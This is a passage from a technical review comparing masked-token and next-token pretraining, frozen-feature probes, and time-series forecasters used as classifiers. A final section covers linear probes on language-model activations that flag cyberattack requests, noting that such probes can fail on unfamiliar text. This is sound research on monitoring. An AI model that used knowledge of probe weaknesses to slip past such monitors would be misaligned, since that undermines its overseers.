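Masked-token training scores higher on average at every model size, and its lead grows with the model. But nearly all of the lead comes from the two tasks that use pairs of texts. On sentiment, the only task that labels a single text, the difference is less than half a point, which is within the uncertainty of the fine-tuning runs.

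The share of hidden tokens also affects the result. At 610 million parameters, average accuracy was 87.6% with 20% of the tokens hidden and 86.4% with 30%, but no single share was best at every size. *UltraBERT* (2026) reports a more consistent pattern in models trained until they stopped improving. These models' classification scores fell steadily as the share of hidden tokens rose towards 50%, at three sizes from 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A comparison that hides 40% of the tokens may therefore underrate masked-token training when there is plenty of data.

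Weller and colleagues trained on far more text. Their Ettin models come in pairs, one masked-token model and one next-token model, with the same architecture, data and training recipe. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained most of them on about 2 trillion tokens and the largest pair on a third of that. The masked-token model was better at every size at judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 400 million parameters it scored 91.3%, higher than both the next-token model of the same size (88.2%) and the one with 1 billion parameters (89.9%).

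At 1 billion parameters, the next-token model trails by 1.9 points in the Ettin suite and by 12.5 points in the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the larger gap. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with two-sided attention, which the next-token models had never used. They did so for at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples each, which covers less than a tenth of this task's training set. Their 1-billion-parameter next-token model also did worse on this task than their 210-million-parameter one, which suggests that the larger model adapted poorly.

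### Separating the task from the direction of attention

Testing whether the task or the attention causes the difference requires changing one without the other. Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, using models trained on 100 billion tokens. They moved the hidden tokens to the end of each document and recorded their original positions. A model with left-only attention could then fill a gap using the words on both sides of it, even though its states for the ordinary words reflected only what came before them.

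These are average accuracies over six tasks after fine-tuning, with each model keeping the kind of attention it had in pretraining:

| Training task | Attention | 125M parameters | 355M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Left-only | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Masked token | Left-only | 82.7% | 85.2% |
| Masked token | Two-sided | 84.4% | 88.0% |

With left-only attention in both models, next-token training was slightly better than masked-token training. Giving the masked-token model two-sided attention added 1.7 points at the smaller size and 2.8 at the larger, which put it ahead. So the masked-token task alone gave no advantage, at least with 15% of the tokens hidden.

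The fourth combination, next-token training with fully two-sided attention, is impossible because the model could see the token it has to predict. The closest version uses two-sided attention for an opening stretch of the document and predicts only the tokens after it. Fine-tuned with two-sided attention, this model scored 83.5% and 86.2%, so it gained much less from two-sided attention than the masked-token model did. Artetxe and colleagues suggest that a model learns to use two-sided attention well only if its training task also requires context from both sides. This model also had fewer tokens to learn from, which could explain part of the shortfall. Attention probably matters more than the training task, but two-sided attention seems to work best with a task that needs it.

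Their results for separate tasks show the same split between single texts and pairs. At 6.7 billion parameters, the next-token model scored 96.7% on film-review sentiment and the two-sided masked-token model scored 96.8%. On the four tasks with pairs of texts, the next-token model averaged 87.2% and the masked-token model 90.7%. Across the five model sizes, the next-token model's sentiment score ranged from 0.4 points above the masked-token model's to 1.4 points below it.

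Left-only attention is a plausible cause of this split. When a next-token model processes a pair of sentences, its states for the first sentence cannot reflect anything in the second, so it has to make the comparison while processing the second. With a single review, the state at the last word can draw on the full text. The sentiment scores are also too high to leave much room for a gap, so a harder single-text task might show a larger one.

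Researchers disagree about whether to switch a next-token model to two-sided attention for fine-tuning. Artetxe and colleagues found that switching lowered scores by 8 to 10 points at every model size. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters did better with two-sided attention. Different ways of pooling the states may partly explain the conflicting results. Artetxe and colleagues classified from a single token at the end of the text, which suits left-only attention, while the Gemma comparison used whichever pooling method worked best with two-sided attention.

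A probe fitted to a next-token model's frozen features should use the model's original attention, because the weights can't adapt to a change. *Token Prepending* (2024) tested two ways of allowing two-sided attention in a next-token model without retraining it, and both made its sentence vectors much worse.

### Two phases of training and conversion

A model can also train on both tasks in turn. Next-token models learn faster at first, probably because every token contributes to the loss. At 610 million parameters, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' next-token model averaged 78.6% on the three classification tasks after 5,000 steps, while their masked-token model averaged 72.5%. By 20,000 steps the masked-token model was ahead, with 85.6% to the next-token model's 82.7%.

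This suggests starting with next-token training and then switching to masked-token training. With a fixed total of 42,000 steps, using about a quarter for next-token training and the rest for masked-token training gave an average accuracy of 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for masked-token training alone and 83.6% for next-token training alone. Using three-quarters of the steps for next-token training still matched the accuracy of masked-token training alone.

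Converting a finished next-token model worked too. After 22,000 more steps of masked-token training, the converted model averaged 88.4%, while a masked-token model with the same extra training reached 87.5%. On sentiment, the scores were 93.6% and 92.2%. The converted model had started 3.4 points behind, so it had evidently learned a lot from next-token training that it could not use until it was trained with two-sided attention.

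Weller and colleagues got a different result when they converted their finished Ettin models in both directions, with another 50 billion tokens for most sizes and fewer for the largest. Their conversion to gap-filling predicts each hidden token from the state at the position before it, so that the output stays in the place where a next-token model would put it. *GPT or BERT* (2024) uses the same shift to train a single network on both tasks at once. These are the accuracies on judging whether one sentence follows from another:

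| Size | Masked token | Next token | Next token, then masked | Masked, then next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| 68M | 87.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| 150M | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| 400M | 91.3% | 88.2% | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| 1B | 91.8% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 90.5% |

Converting a next-token model to gap-filling barely helped, and at the two largest sizes it lowered the score. Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of data. With 100 billion tokens, a model still benefits from the faster learning of next-token training, but with 2 trillion that early advantage no longer matters.

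The length of the conversion may matter just as much. In the smaller study, the converted model filled about 21 billion gaps, roughly half as many as the original masked-token model filled in its whole training. A converted Ettin model filled about 7.5 billion, while its masked-token twin filled nearly 600 billion. The Ettin experiment therefore shows that a brief conversion, like most conversions in practice, is not enough after very long next-token training. It leaves open whether next-token training is a poor start for a model that will then get a lot of masked-token training.

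The models in the last column switched from masked-token training to next-token prediction, and they beat the models that had only ever predicted the next token by 0.6 to 2.2 points. They also beat the converted gap-fillers at every size. The kind of attention a model ends up with cannot explain these results, so long masked-token training must leave something useful in the weights that remains after the switch. The extra training on high-quality text could account for some of the lead over the plain next-token models, but not for the lead over the converted gap-fillers, which were trained on that text too.

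The benefit of next-token training can also last after a model returns to gap-filling. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted gap-filling models to medical text. One version trained on gap-filling throughout. The other predicted the next token for most of the training, then returned to gap-filling for a final phase a tenth as long. Both used the same data and computing power. With the French model of 150 million parameters, the next-token detour raised the average score on eight tasks from 58.9% to 61.6%. The gain averaged 3.6 points on the six classification tasks and 0.3 on the two tasks that label individual words. In English, where the original model had probably already seen medical text, the average gain was under one point.

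Both versions end with two-sided attention and the same final task, so the gain must come from the detour. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze the lowest eight layers during the next-token phase, the gain disappeared, but when they froze the next seven instead, it remained. They think the cause is the denser training signal, which changed the lower layers far more than masked-token training did. Their experiment does not separate the effect of this signal from that of the temporary switch to left-only attention. Keeping left-only attention during the detour but computing the loss on only 30% of the tokens, the share hidden in the masked-token version, would help separate the two.

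### Good fine-tuned scores with poor frozen features

All the text classification scores so far come from fine-tuning, which can make up for features that are hard to read. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) compares fine-tuning with linear probes fitted to the averaged last-layer states of several gap-filling models. Its scores are averages over GLUE, a standard set of English tasks.

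| Model | Fine-tuned | Frozen, with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, modern version | 86.4 | 67.4 |
| CrossBERT | 86.6 | 73.8 |
| NeoBERT | 88.8 | 58.7 |

NeoBERT has the best fine-tuned score of the three and by far the worst frozen one. Increasing model size improves gap-filling but does not fix poor frozen scores. A version of BERT with 1.21 billion parameters scored 64.6 with a frozen probe, lower than the 239-million-parameter version in the table.

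Dervishi and colleagues suspect that the last layers of a masked-token model specialise in recovering the hidden tokens. Reading an earlier layer raised the smaller BERT's score slightly, from 67.4 to 70.2. Their own design, CrossBERT, fills the gaps with a small separate network that can read only the main network's output. This hardly changed the fine-tuned score but improved the frozen one by more than six points. Next-token models can have a similar problem. In Shai and colleagues' transformers, the belief state could not be read accurately from the last layer alone.

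Touchent and de la Clergerie also tested frozen models by inserting an invented medical fact into documents of up to 8,192 tokens and fitting a probe to detect it from a single summary state. The model that had temporarily switched to next-token prediction during training reached 62.2% accuracy. The other reached 51.6%, which may be no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The difference was largest when the fact was in the middle of the document. Both models had finished their training with gap-filling, so this was not a test of an ordinary next-token model.

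None of these studies fits the same probe to next-token and masked-token text models that match in size and training data, though that comparison would be the most informative about the features themselves. Weller and colleagues have released the Ettin model pairs, along with more than 200 checkpoints from their training, so the comparison would only require fitting probes to each layer of both models in a pair and of an untrained copy.

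## Time-series forecasters used as classifiers

Researchers train forecasting models on millions of unlabelled time series, such as electricity use, traffic and sales, so that one network can forecast a series it has never seen. *Pre-trained Forecasting Models* (Auer, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) found that frozen states from the best of these forecasters classify time series about as well as networks pretrained for classification. *Big Models, Small Gains* (Jain, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that two forecasters almost always did worse than strong methods that use no pretraining. The two findings are compatible because *Pre-trained Forecasting Models* left those methods out of its comparison.

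### What TiRex learns to predict

The best frozen features in the first study came from TiRex, a recurrent network with 35 million parameters that Auer, Podest and colleagues introduced in *TiRex* (2025). It uses the xLSTM, a newer form of LSTM designed to work at larger scale, and processes a series as follows:

1. It subtracts the series' mean and divides by its standard deviation, which puts megawatts and heartbeats on the same scale.
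2. It cuts the series into patches of 32 values. Each patch is one step for the recurrent layers.
3. After every patch, it forecasts the next 32 values. For each value it gives nine quantiles, from a level that the true value should fall below 10% of the time to one that it should fall below 90% of the time.

For a quantile q, a true value y and a forecast ŷ, the loss is

$$\ell_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } \hat{y} \le y \\ (1-q)\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

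For the 90% quantile, a forecast that is 2 too low has a loss of 1.8, while one that is 2 too high has a loss of 0.2. The loss is therefore lowest on average when the true value exceeds the forecast 10% of the time. Training averages this loss over all nine quantiles and all 32 values.

Copying the last value is less useful when predicting 32 values at once than in ordinary next-step prediction, since the last value is often a poor guide to the one 32 steps later. In the speech experiments, APC predicted a single frame a fixed distance ahead, whereas TiRex has to forecast near and distant values together. The time covered by 32 values depends on the data, from more than a day for hourly electricity use to about an eighth of a second for a heart recording with 250 samples per second.

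TiRex's training also hides random runs of patches from the network, so it has to forecast across the gap using only the information held in its state. This resembles gap-filling, except that the network predicts values only from earlier ones. TiRex was trained on 47.5 million series, some of them synthetic.

Google's TimesFM predicts forward like TiRex but is a transformer. Salesforce's Moirai is trained to fill in hidden stretches of a series, so good features from it are not evidence that strict next-step prediction produces good features.

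### Frozen forecasters on small datasets

Auer and colleagues tested the forecasters on about 150 datasets from two standard archives, UCR for single-channel series and UEA for multichannel series. They froze each network, averaged each layer's hidden states over all steps, and joined the averages into one vector. They processed each channel separately and joined the results. They then trained a standard classifier on these features, mainly a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

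The table shows average accuracies over both archives. The two additions in the last column are explained below.

| Model | Pretrained for | Frozen states | With two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | Forecasting | 79% | 80% |
| Moirai (large) | Forecasting | 78% | 78% |
| TimesFM 2.0 | Forecasting | 77% | 78% |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | Forecasting | 76% | 78% |
| TimesFM 1.0 | Forecasting | 73% | 74% |
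| Chronos (base) | Forecasting | 71% | 75% |
| Toto | Forecasting | 71% | 73% |
| Mantis | Classification | 78% | – |
| NuTime | Classification | 67% | – |
| Moment (large) | General use | 62% | – |
| Dynamic time warping | No pretraining | 73% | – |

Dynamic time warping is an old method that stretches and squeezes two series to line them up, then gives a new series the label of its closest match in the training set.

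Auer and colleagues point out that the pretraining data for Mantis and NuTime included the archives' training series, while the forecasters' did not. This probably helped Mantis only a little. *MantisV2* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retrained the original Mantis on 100,000 synthetic series, and it reached 78.8% on the UCR archive, compared with 79.2% for the version trained on 1.89 million series, including some from the archive.

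The ranking also depends on the classifier. With a linear classifier, TiRex and Moirai scored 77% and Mantis 76%. With a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training example, Mantis scored 76%, Moirai 75% and TiRex 74%. Auer and colleagues suggest that pretraining for classification places similar classes close together, and that a forecaster's features hold the same information but extracting it takes a stronger classifier.

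Models that forecast better also tended to classify better. Within model families, TimesFM 2.0 scored four points higher than TimesFM 1.0, and Chronos-Bolt scored five points higher than Chronos. This fits the idea that learning to forecast produces the useful features, but it is weaker evidence than Puri and colleagues' runs on product reviews, which kept the architecture and training text the same. The comparison here covers only a few models, and the newer forecasters differ from the older ones in many ways. Chronos and Toto also classified clearly worse than their forecasting scores would suggest.

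The results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. With both additions, TiRex reached 95% on FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, where dynamic time warping reached 55%. On Lightning2, dynamic time warping scored 87% and TiRex 75%, but the test set has only 61 series, so the gap is about seven series. Some datasets hardly test a recurrent network's memory. Each series in ItalyPowerDemand has 24 readings, which fit into a single TiRex patch, and TiRex scored 96% on that dataset and dynamic time warping 95%.

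Auer and colleagues ran no random-weight control, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy came from training on forecasting. The only method without pretraining they compared against was dynamic time warping, which is much weaker than the best such methods. They acknowledge leaving those methods out and argue that earlier work had already found networks such as Mantis to be competitive with them.

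### Why the last state does poorly

The obvious place to read a forecaster is the last step of the last layer, which produces the final forecast. For TiRex, this was the worst option that Auer and colleagues tried:

| States given to the classifier | TiRex | TimesFM 2.0 | Moirai (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over steps, all layers joined | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Last step, all layers joined | 75% | 77% | 76% |
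| Mean over steps, last layer | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Last step, last layer | 70% | 70% | 71% |

In slides on the same work, Auer, Klotz and colleagues suggest that the last layer is probably too close to the forecast, and that the last step does not retain everything important from the series. Both explanations fit earlier results. The last layer alone also did poorly in Shai and colleagues' transformers, and under the short-memory theorem, a forecaster can be good without retaining early events.

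The two problems affected some models more than others. TimesFM lost seven points when the classifier used only the last layer, but nothing when the classifier used only the last step. The last step may have been enough because a transformer can attend directly to earlier steps, but Moirai is also a transformer and lost a little in both cases.

Joining the layers gives the classifier many more features, which could help on its own. But averaging TiRex's layers still gave 78%, with no more features than the last layer alone, so most of the benefit comes from using the earlier layers. Feofanov and colleagues tested TiRex one layer at a time and also found that early layers classify best, much as intermediate layers often do in language models. They used the fifth layer, which let them discard more than half of the network.

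The two additions in the table of accuracies restore information that forecasters tend to lose. Suppose two machines heat up and cool down in the same daily pattern, but one runs 20 degrees hotter. After TiRex subtracts the mean from each series, the two are identical. A forecaster can add the mean back at the end, but a classifier needs it if the label is "overheating". Auer and colleagues therefore split each original series into eight parts and gave the classifier the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each part. In a test on sine waves that differed only in their average level, TiRex's states alone did not separate the waves by level, but the states combined with these statistics did.

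The other addition is a second set of features from a differenced copy of the series, in which each value is the change since the previous one. If a series climbs steadily from 100 to 200 with a small wobble, the climb dominates the original values, but differencing reduces it to a small constant and makes the wobble much easier to detect.

Together these additions raised TiRex's average by only one point and Chronos's by four. But an average over many datasets can understate the value of the amplitude statistics, because level and scale matter a great deal for some labels and not at all for others.

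### Why random kernels are hard to beat

MiniRocket, a fast classifier with no pretraining, is a much harder baseline for a forecaster to beat than dynamic time warping. It is based on ROCKET (Dempster et al., 2020), which applies thousands of random kernels to a series.

A kernel is a short list of weights. ROCKET slides it along the series and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the values they line up with and adds the results. For example, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) responds to narrow peaks. On the values 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 its outputs are −3, 6 and −3. One of the three outputs is above zero, so the classifier receives 1/3 as a feature. If the weights are spaced ten values apart, the same kernel responds to much slower rises and falls.

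ROCKET draws its kernels' weights, lengths and spacings at random. MiniRocket instead uses 84 fixed kernels of nine weights, each −1 or 2, and applies them with many spacings and thresholds. This gives almost 10,000 features, each the share of positions where a kernel's output exceeds a threshold. Training fits only a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights.

MiniRocket counts how often certain short shapes occur over the whole series, so an early event matters as much as a late one. Counting suits time series because many classes differ in how often these shapes occur. For example, walking and climbing stairs produce different patterns of jolts in a phone's motion sensor. MiniRocket also works on the original values, so a violent jolt and a gentle one can give different features.

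MiniRocket is in effect a random-weight control designed to classify well. An untrained copy of a forecaster also computes arbitrary features, as Wieting and Kiela's random sentence encoders do, but its architecture was not chosen for classification. A forecaster can therefore easily beat its own untrained copy and still lose to MiniRocket.

### Six larger datasets

Jain and colleagues tested the frozen features of two forecasters. Reverso has 2.6 million parameters and reads one value at a time, while Chronos-Bolt has 205 million and reads patches of 16. They compared these features with MiniRocket, MultiRocket, Hydra and Quant, none of which uses pretraining. MultiRocket applies kernels to both the original and the differenced series and summarises each output in four ways. Hydra puts kernels into groups and counts how often each kernel is the best match in its group. Quant gives the quantiles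 of many fixed intervals to a set of decision trees.

The six datasets come from the MONSTER collection and contain between 10,299 and 626,180 series each, while a typical dataset in the UCR and UEA archives has only a few hundred. Jain and colleagues trained the classifiers on 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels. Even the 1% setting includes at least 78 labelled series, so the experiment doesn't test learning from a handful of examples.

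The table shows how many percentage points the best frozen features scored above the best method without pretraining. A negative number means the forecaster's features scored lower.

| Dataset | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCIActivity (phone motion) | −16.9 | −5.1 | −1.9 |
| WISDM2 (phone motion) | −4.8 | −4.1 | −2.4 |
| CrowdSourced (brain activity) | +0.3 (tie) | −1.3 | −0.3 (tie) |
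| InsectSound (wingbeats) | −3.9 | −6.0 | −7.2 |
| FordChallenge (vehicle sensors) | −11.1 | −8.9 | – |
| LenDB (earthquakes) | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

The forecasters lost in 15 of the 17 settings and tied in two, where a tie means that the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Both ties are on CrowdSourced, where the results varied so much that they are weak evidence either way. Changing only MiniRocket's random seed moved its accuracy there from 59.1% to 65.5%.

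On three of the six datasets, the forecasters were furthest behind MiniRocket with 1% of the labels, even though pretrained features should help most when labels are scarce, as they did for ULMFiT and the sentiment unit. In those earlier experiments on text, the baseline was usually a large network that had to learn everything from the labels. MiniRocket computes the same features however few labels there are, so it has the same advantage as a frozen network.

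Part of the 16.9-point gap on UCIActivity comes from the choice of classifier. Jain and colleagues used the same penalised linear classifier for the forecasters as for the random kernels. In a separate test with more of Reverso's features, replacing the linear classifier with a random forest raised accuracy with 1% of the labels from 70.1% to 81.0%. That is still 12 points below the best method without pretraining. On InsectSound, the random forest made Reverso worse.

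The comparison also takes the best of six forecaster versions and the best of four rival methods on each dataset, which slightly favours the forecasters. But someone who had picked MiniRocket in advance would have seen more even results. With 1% of the labels, the best frozen features beat MiniRocket by 16 points on LenDB and by 4 on CrowdSourced, and were almost level with it on InsectSound. On LenDB, the forecasters lost to Quant, which beat every kernel-based method, including MiniRocket.

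### How much the forecasting contributed

Jain and colleagues also compared each pretrained forecaster with an untrained copy that had random weights. The pretrained forecasters did better on five of the six datasets, in every test split. The exception was again CrowdSourced, where only Reverso clearly beat its untrained copy, and only with fewer labels.

The largest gain from pretraining was 22.9 points, for Chronos-Bolt on UCIActivity with mean pooling and 1% of the labels. Mean pooling worked poorly for the random copy. With max pooling, the copy rose from 44.8% to 59.2% and the pretrained model from 67.8% to 71.5%, so the gain shrank to about 12 points. On LenDB with mean pooling, pretraining improved Chronos-Bolt by 15 to 17 points at every number of labels tested.

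These gains are impressive because the pretraining data differed so much from the labelled data. Reverso was pretrained mainly on series about energy, traffic, weather, sales, web use, computing and epidemics. None of its pretraining datasets had a name that indicated human activity, brain activity or audio. Learning to forecast evidently taught it some patterns that also occur in those recordings.

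On InsectSound, though, most of the accuracy did not require pretraining. The task is to identify which of ten groups of flying insects made a sound, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Features for InsectSound | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude statistics alone | 21.0% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Reverso with random weights | 55.3% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| Reverso after pretraining | 57.4% | 68.8% | 73.4% |
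| Best method without pretraining | 63.5% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

Pretraining added 2.1 points of the increase from 21.0% to 57.4%, and the untrained architecture accounted for nearly all the rest. Without the second row, the whole increase would look like strong evidence for forecasting.

Jain and colleagues almost made a similar mistake. In exploratory tests with 1% of the labels, MiniRocket gained 2.6 points on InsectSound when they also applied it to Reverso's hidden states. The gain was 2.7 points with the random copy, so the forecasting had contributed nothing. Adding the same number of extra features from the original series did not help, so the untrained network was transforming the input in a useful way.

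### Attempts to close the gap

Both forecasters rescale each input series, which removes its amplitude, so Jain and colleagues added the amplitude statistics back. These raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points on UCIActivity and by 1 to 4 on WISDM2 and FordChallenge, but made little difference on the other datasets. With all the UCIActivity labels, they raised Chronos-Bolt's accuracy from 88.3% to 94.7%, while the best method without pretraining reached 96.6%. Lost amplitude therefore explained most of the gap with all the labels, but much less of it with 1% of them. Adding the same statistics to MiniRocket changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 points, as expected, because it already had the original values.

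On FordChallenge, the statistics did better without the forecasters' features. With 1% of the labels, they scored 78.7% alone and at most 73.7% with those features. This dataset has 30 channels, so Chronos-Bolt produces about 23,000 features per series, and some training sets had only 290 labelled series. The linear classifier may have overfitted the forecaster's features and made too little use of the 960 statistics.

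Fine-tuning Reverso didn't close the gap either. The results below are for 1% of the labels.

| Method | UCIActivity | CrowdSourced | InsectSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverso, fine-tuned | 66.9% | 64.4% | 62.0% |
| Same network trained from scratch | 59.2% | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| Reverso, frozen, with amplitude statistics | 67.3% | 64.2% | 56.8% |
| Best method without pretraining | 93.8% | 67.0% | 63.4% |

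The pretrained weights were a better starting point than random ones in 17 of 18 runs. Fine-tuning helped most on InsectSound, where the fine-tuned network came within 1.5 points of Quant. But the network did not receive the amplitude statistics, which hurt its results considerably on UCIActivity. With 10% of the labels there, it reached 84.5%, while the frozen features with the statistics reached 91.6%. Jain and colleagues fixed the training settings in advance rather than tuning them for each dataset, so better fine-tuning is probably possible, but it would need a very large improvement to match MiniRocket on UCIActivity.

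Finally, they gave MiniRocket an extra channel containing Reverso's forecast errors, since surprising moments in a series might help identify its class. For comparison, they tried the differenced series as the extra channel, which is the forecast error of a forecaster that always predicts the last value.

The copying forecaster's errors gave higher average accuracy than Reverso's in all 12 settings. On InsectSound with 1% of the labels, MiniRocket scored 59.7% alone, 60.8% with Reverso's errors and 62.3% with the copying forecaster's errors. Reverso's errors took between 41 minutes and 2.7 hours to compute for each test split, while the copying forecaster's took seconds.

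This comparison put Reverso at a slight disadvantage. To save time, Jain and colleagues had it forecast 16 values at once, so its errors come from forecasts one to 16 steps ahead, whereas the differences always span one step. New forecasts at every step might have given cleaner errors but would have taken much longer. The method also differs from training one predictor per class and comparing their errors, because Reverso is a single general forecaster and nothing in its training makes its errors larger for one class than for another.

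### Networks pretrained for classification

Pretraining on a task other than forecasting may work better for classification. MantisV2, the successor to Mantis, is pretrained on two million synthetic series. It takes two random crops of the same series, each at least 80% of its length, stretches both to full length, and learns to give them similar vectors while keeping the vectors of other series different. This encourages it to ignore small changes in timing, which often don't affect the label but would matter for forecasting.

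Feofanov and colleagues compared MantisV2, TiRex and other networks by training a random forest on their frozen features. MantisV2 came first on the UCR archive, and TiRex and a newer forecaster, Chronos-2, also did well. On seven datasets of human movement, MantisV2 averaged 75.6% and TiRex 69.9%, with MantisV2 winning on all seven. On 11 datasets of brain recordings, the averages were much closer, at 73.6% for MantisV2 and 72.2% for TiRex.

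The UCR result probably overstates MantisV2's performance somewhat, since Feofanov and colleagues used that archive to choose its design. The comparison on human movement is stronger evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training task. MantisV2 receives the mean and standard deviation of each part of the original series. TiRex had neither the amplitude statistics nor the differenced copy that Auer and colleagues recommend, and the classifier used only one of TiRex's layers.

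Amplitude could explain much of the difference. On two of the movement datasets, simple statistics, including the level and spread of each part, beat TiRex by 88.3% to 79.2% and 97.4% to 94.8%. Jain and colleagues also found that losing amplitude did the most harm on phone-motion data. Giving TiRex the same statistics as MantisV2 would show how much of its deficit comes from its forecasting training.

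A more recent comparison also favours networks pretrained for classification, though by less than it first appears. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 methods on 30 further datasets, using a random forest on frozen features. Three networks pretrained for classification, UniShape, NuTime and Mantis, had average ranks of 5.20, 5.63 and 5.80, where lower is better. The forecasters Chronos and Moirai had 6.33 and 9.00.

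But a random forest trained on the original values, with no network, also had an average rank of 5.80. TS-RAG, which improves Chronos by looking up similar series in a stored collection, had an average rank of 3.97, ahead of all three classification networks. The comparison did not include TiRex, and ranks don't measure the size of the differences in accuracy.

*TiViT* reports state-of-the-art time-series classification with frozen networks pretrained on ordinary images. In Feofanov and colleagues' comparison, such a network averaged 72.2% accuracy on the brain recordings, the same as TiRex, but only 64.5% on human movement. If a network never trained on time series can match TiRex on some tasks, TiRex's good accuracy on those tasks is not evidence that forecasting in particular produced the right features.

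### Why the two studies disagree

Auer and colleagues showed that a good forecaster's features can match those of Mantis. How good that makes them depends on how good Mantis is, and later results suggest that Mantis is not clearly better than MiniRocket. On 128 UCR datasets, Liu and colleagues found an average rank (lower is better) of 8.07 for Mantis, even after fine-tuning, and 7.75 for MiniRocket. HIVE-COTE 2.0, a large combination of classifiers without pretraining, ranked 5.16. Among the existing pretrained networks, only UniShape ranked better than HIVE-COTE 2.0, at 4.47.

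Frozen Mantis features seem to be weaker still. Jain and colleagues cite a comparison on 103 UCR datasets in which ROCKET's features beat those of Mantis and Moment with the same classifier. So TiRex would probably also lose to the best random-kernel methods on the small archives, though none of these studies tested that directly. The studies' different baselines alone can explain most of the apparent disagreement.

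The choice of forecasters may explain some of the rest. Jain and colleagues did not test TiRex, which scored three points higher than Chronos-Bolt in Auer and colleagues' comparison before the additions. A lead of that size would be enough to change the result on LenDB, and perhaps on WISDM2 with all the labels, but it would make little difference to the large gaps on UCIActivity and FordChallenge.

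The methods without pretraining also take less compute to try on a new set of labelled series. On UCIActivity, extracting features for all four took 24 seconds on a CPU. Chronos-Bolt took 31 seconds on a GPU, and Reverso took almost six minutes.

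## Labelling whole texts from a large language model's activations

A company that runs a language model may want to label the texts that pass through it, for example to find requests for help with a cyberattack. The model already computes a hidden state, or activation, for every token, so a linear probe can produce the label with almost no extra computation. Such probes are often right more than 98% of the time on data like their training data, but they can do worse than guessing on new kinds of text.

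### From hidden states to one label

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They take the hidden state $x_j$ of each token j at one layer, near the middle of the model. In the simplest version, the score of a text with n tokens is

$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

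Averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average state, so this is an ordinary mean-pooled linear probe with weights w and constant b. The probe flags any text that scores above a threshold. Other versions use only the highest token score, or learn which tokens to weight most.

Many studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still make many errors at the chosen threshold.

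Most of the models in this work are transformers that had further training after next-token prediction, usually to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A probe for harmful requests may therefore succeed partly because of the refusal training. Older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia had no such training, so they give cleaner evidence of what a model learns from next-token prediction alone.

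### One direction for sentiment

Radford and colleagues found a single unit in their recurrent network that tracked sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, looked for a direction in transformers, meaning a weighted sum of all the numbers in the hidden state. They recorded the hidden state at the positive or negative adjective in each template review.

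One way to find the sentiment direction was to train an ordinary linear probe. Another was to sort the states into two clusters without labels and take the line between the cluster centres. A third, distributed alignment search, looked for the direction that most changes the model's next word when its value is swapped between a positive and a negative review. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, the three directions had cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.95 with each other, where 1 means identical, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

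To test whether the model uses this direction, Tigges and colleagues prompted Pythia-2.8B to classify Treebank sentences. They kept only correctly classified sentences that contained a comma, so the model's accuracy started at 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then replaced the state's value along the direction with an average, which removes the information it carries about the particular sentence.

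| What they removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random direction, at every token | Over 99% |
| The sentiment direction, at every token | 62% |
| The sentiment direction, at commas only | 82% |
| All information specific to the sentence, at commas only | 81% |

On 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, removing the direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%. This experiment removed the direction while the model processed the text, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from their probe's inputs.

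A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have copied some there from the preceding words. Removing everything at the commas did hardly more harm than removing only the sentiment direction, which suggests that little else there matters for this task. In short invented stories about people who love or hate parties, swapping the information at the punctuation changed the model's prediction about as much as swapping it at the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens added after each phrase, swapping at the punctuation had a 15% larger effect. A probe may therefore be able to read a clause's sentiment from the comma or full stop that follows it.

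The random direction is a fairly weak control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction probably captures very little, so removing it should do almost no harm. Removing the direction for another common feature, such as verb tense, would be a harder test.

A probe also doesn't always find the direction that affects the model most. Tigges and colleagues swapped the value along a direction between positive and negative phrases in a single layer of Pythia-1.4B. This flipped the model's answer 53.5% of the time with the direction from distributed alignment search, and 16.8% of the time with the linear probe's. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it is trained directly to change the model's answer.

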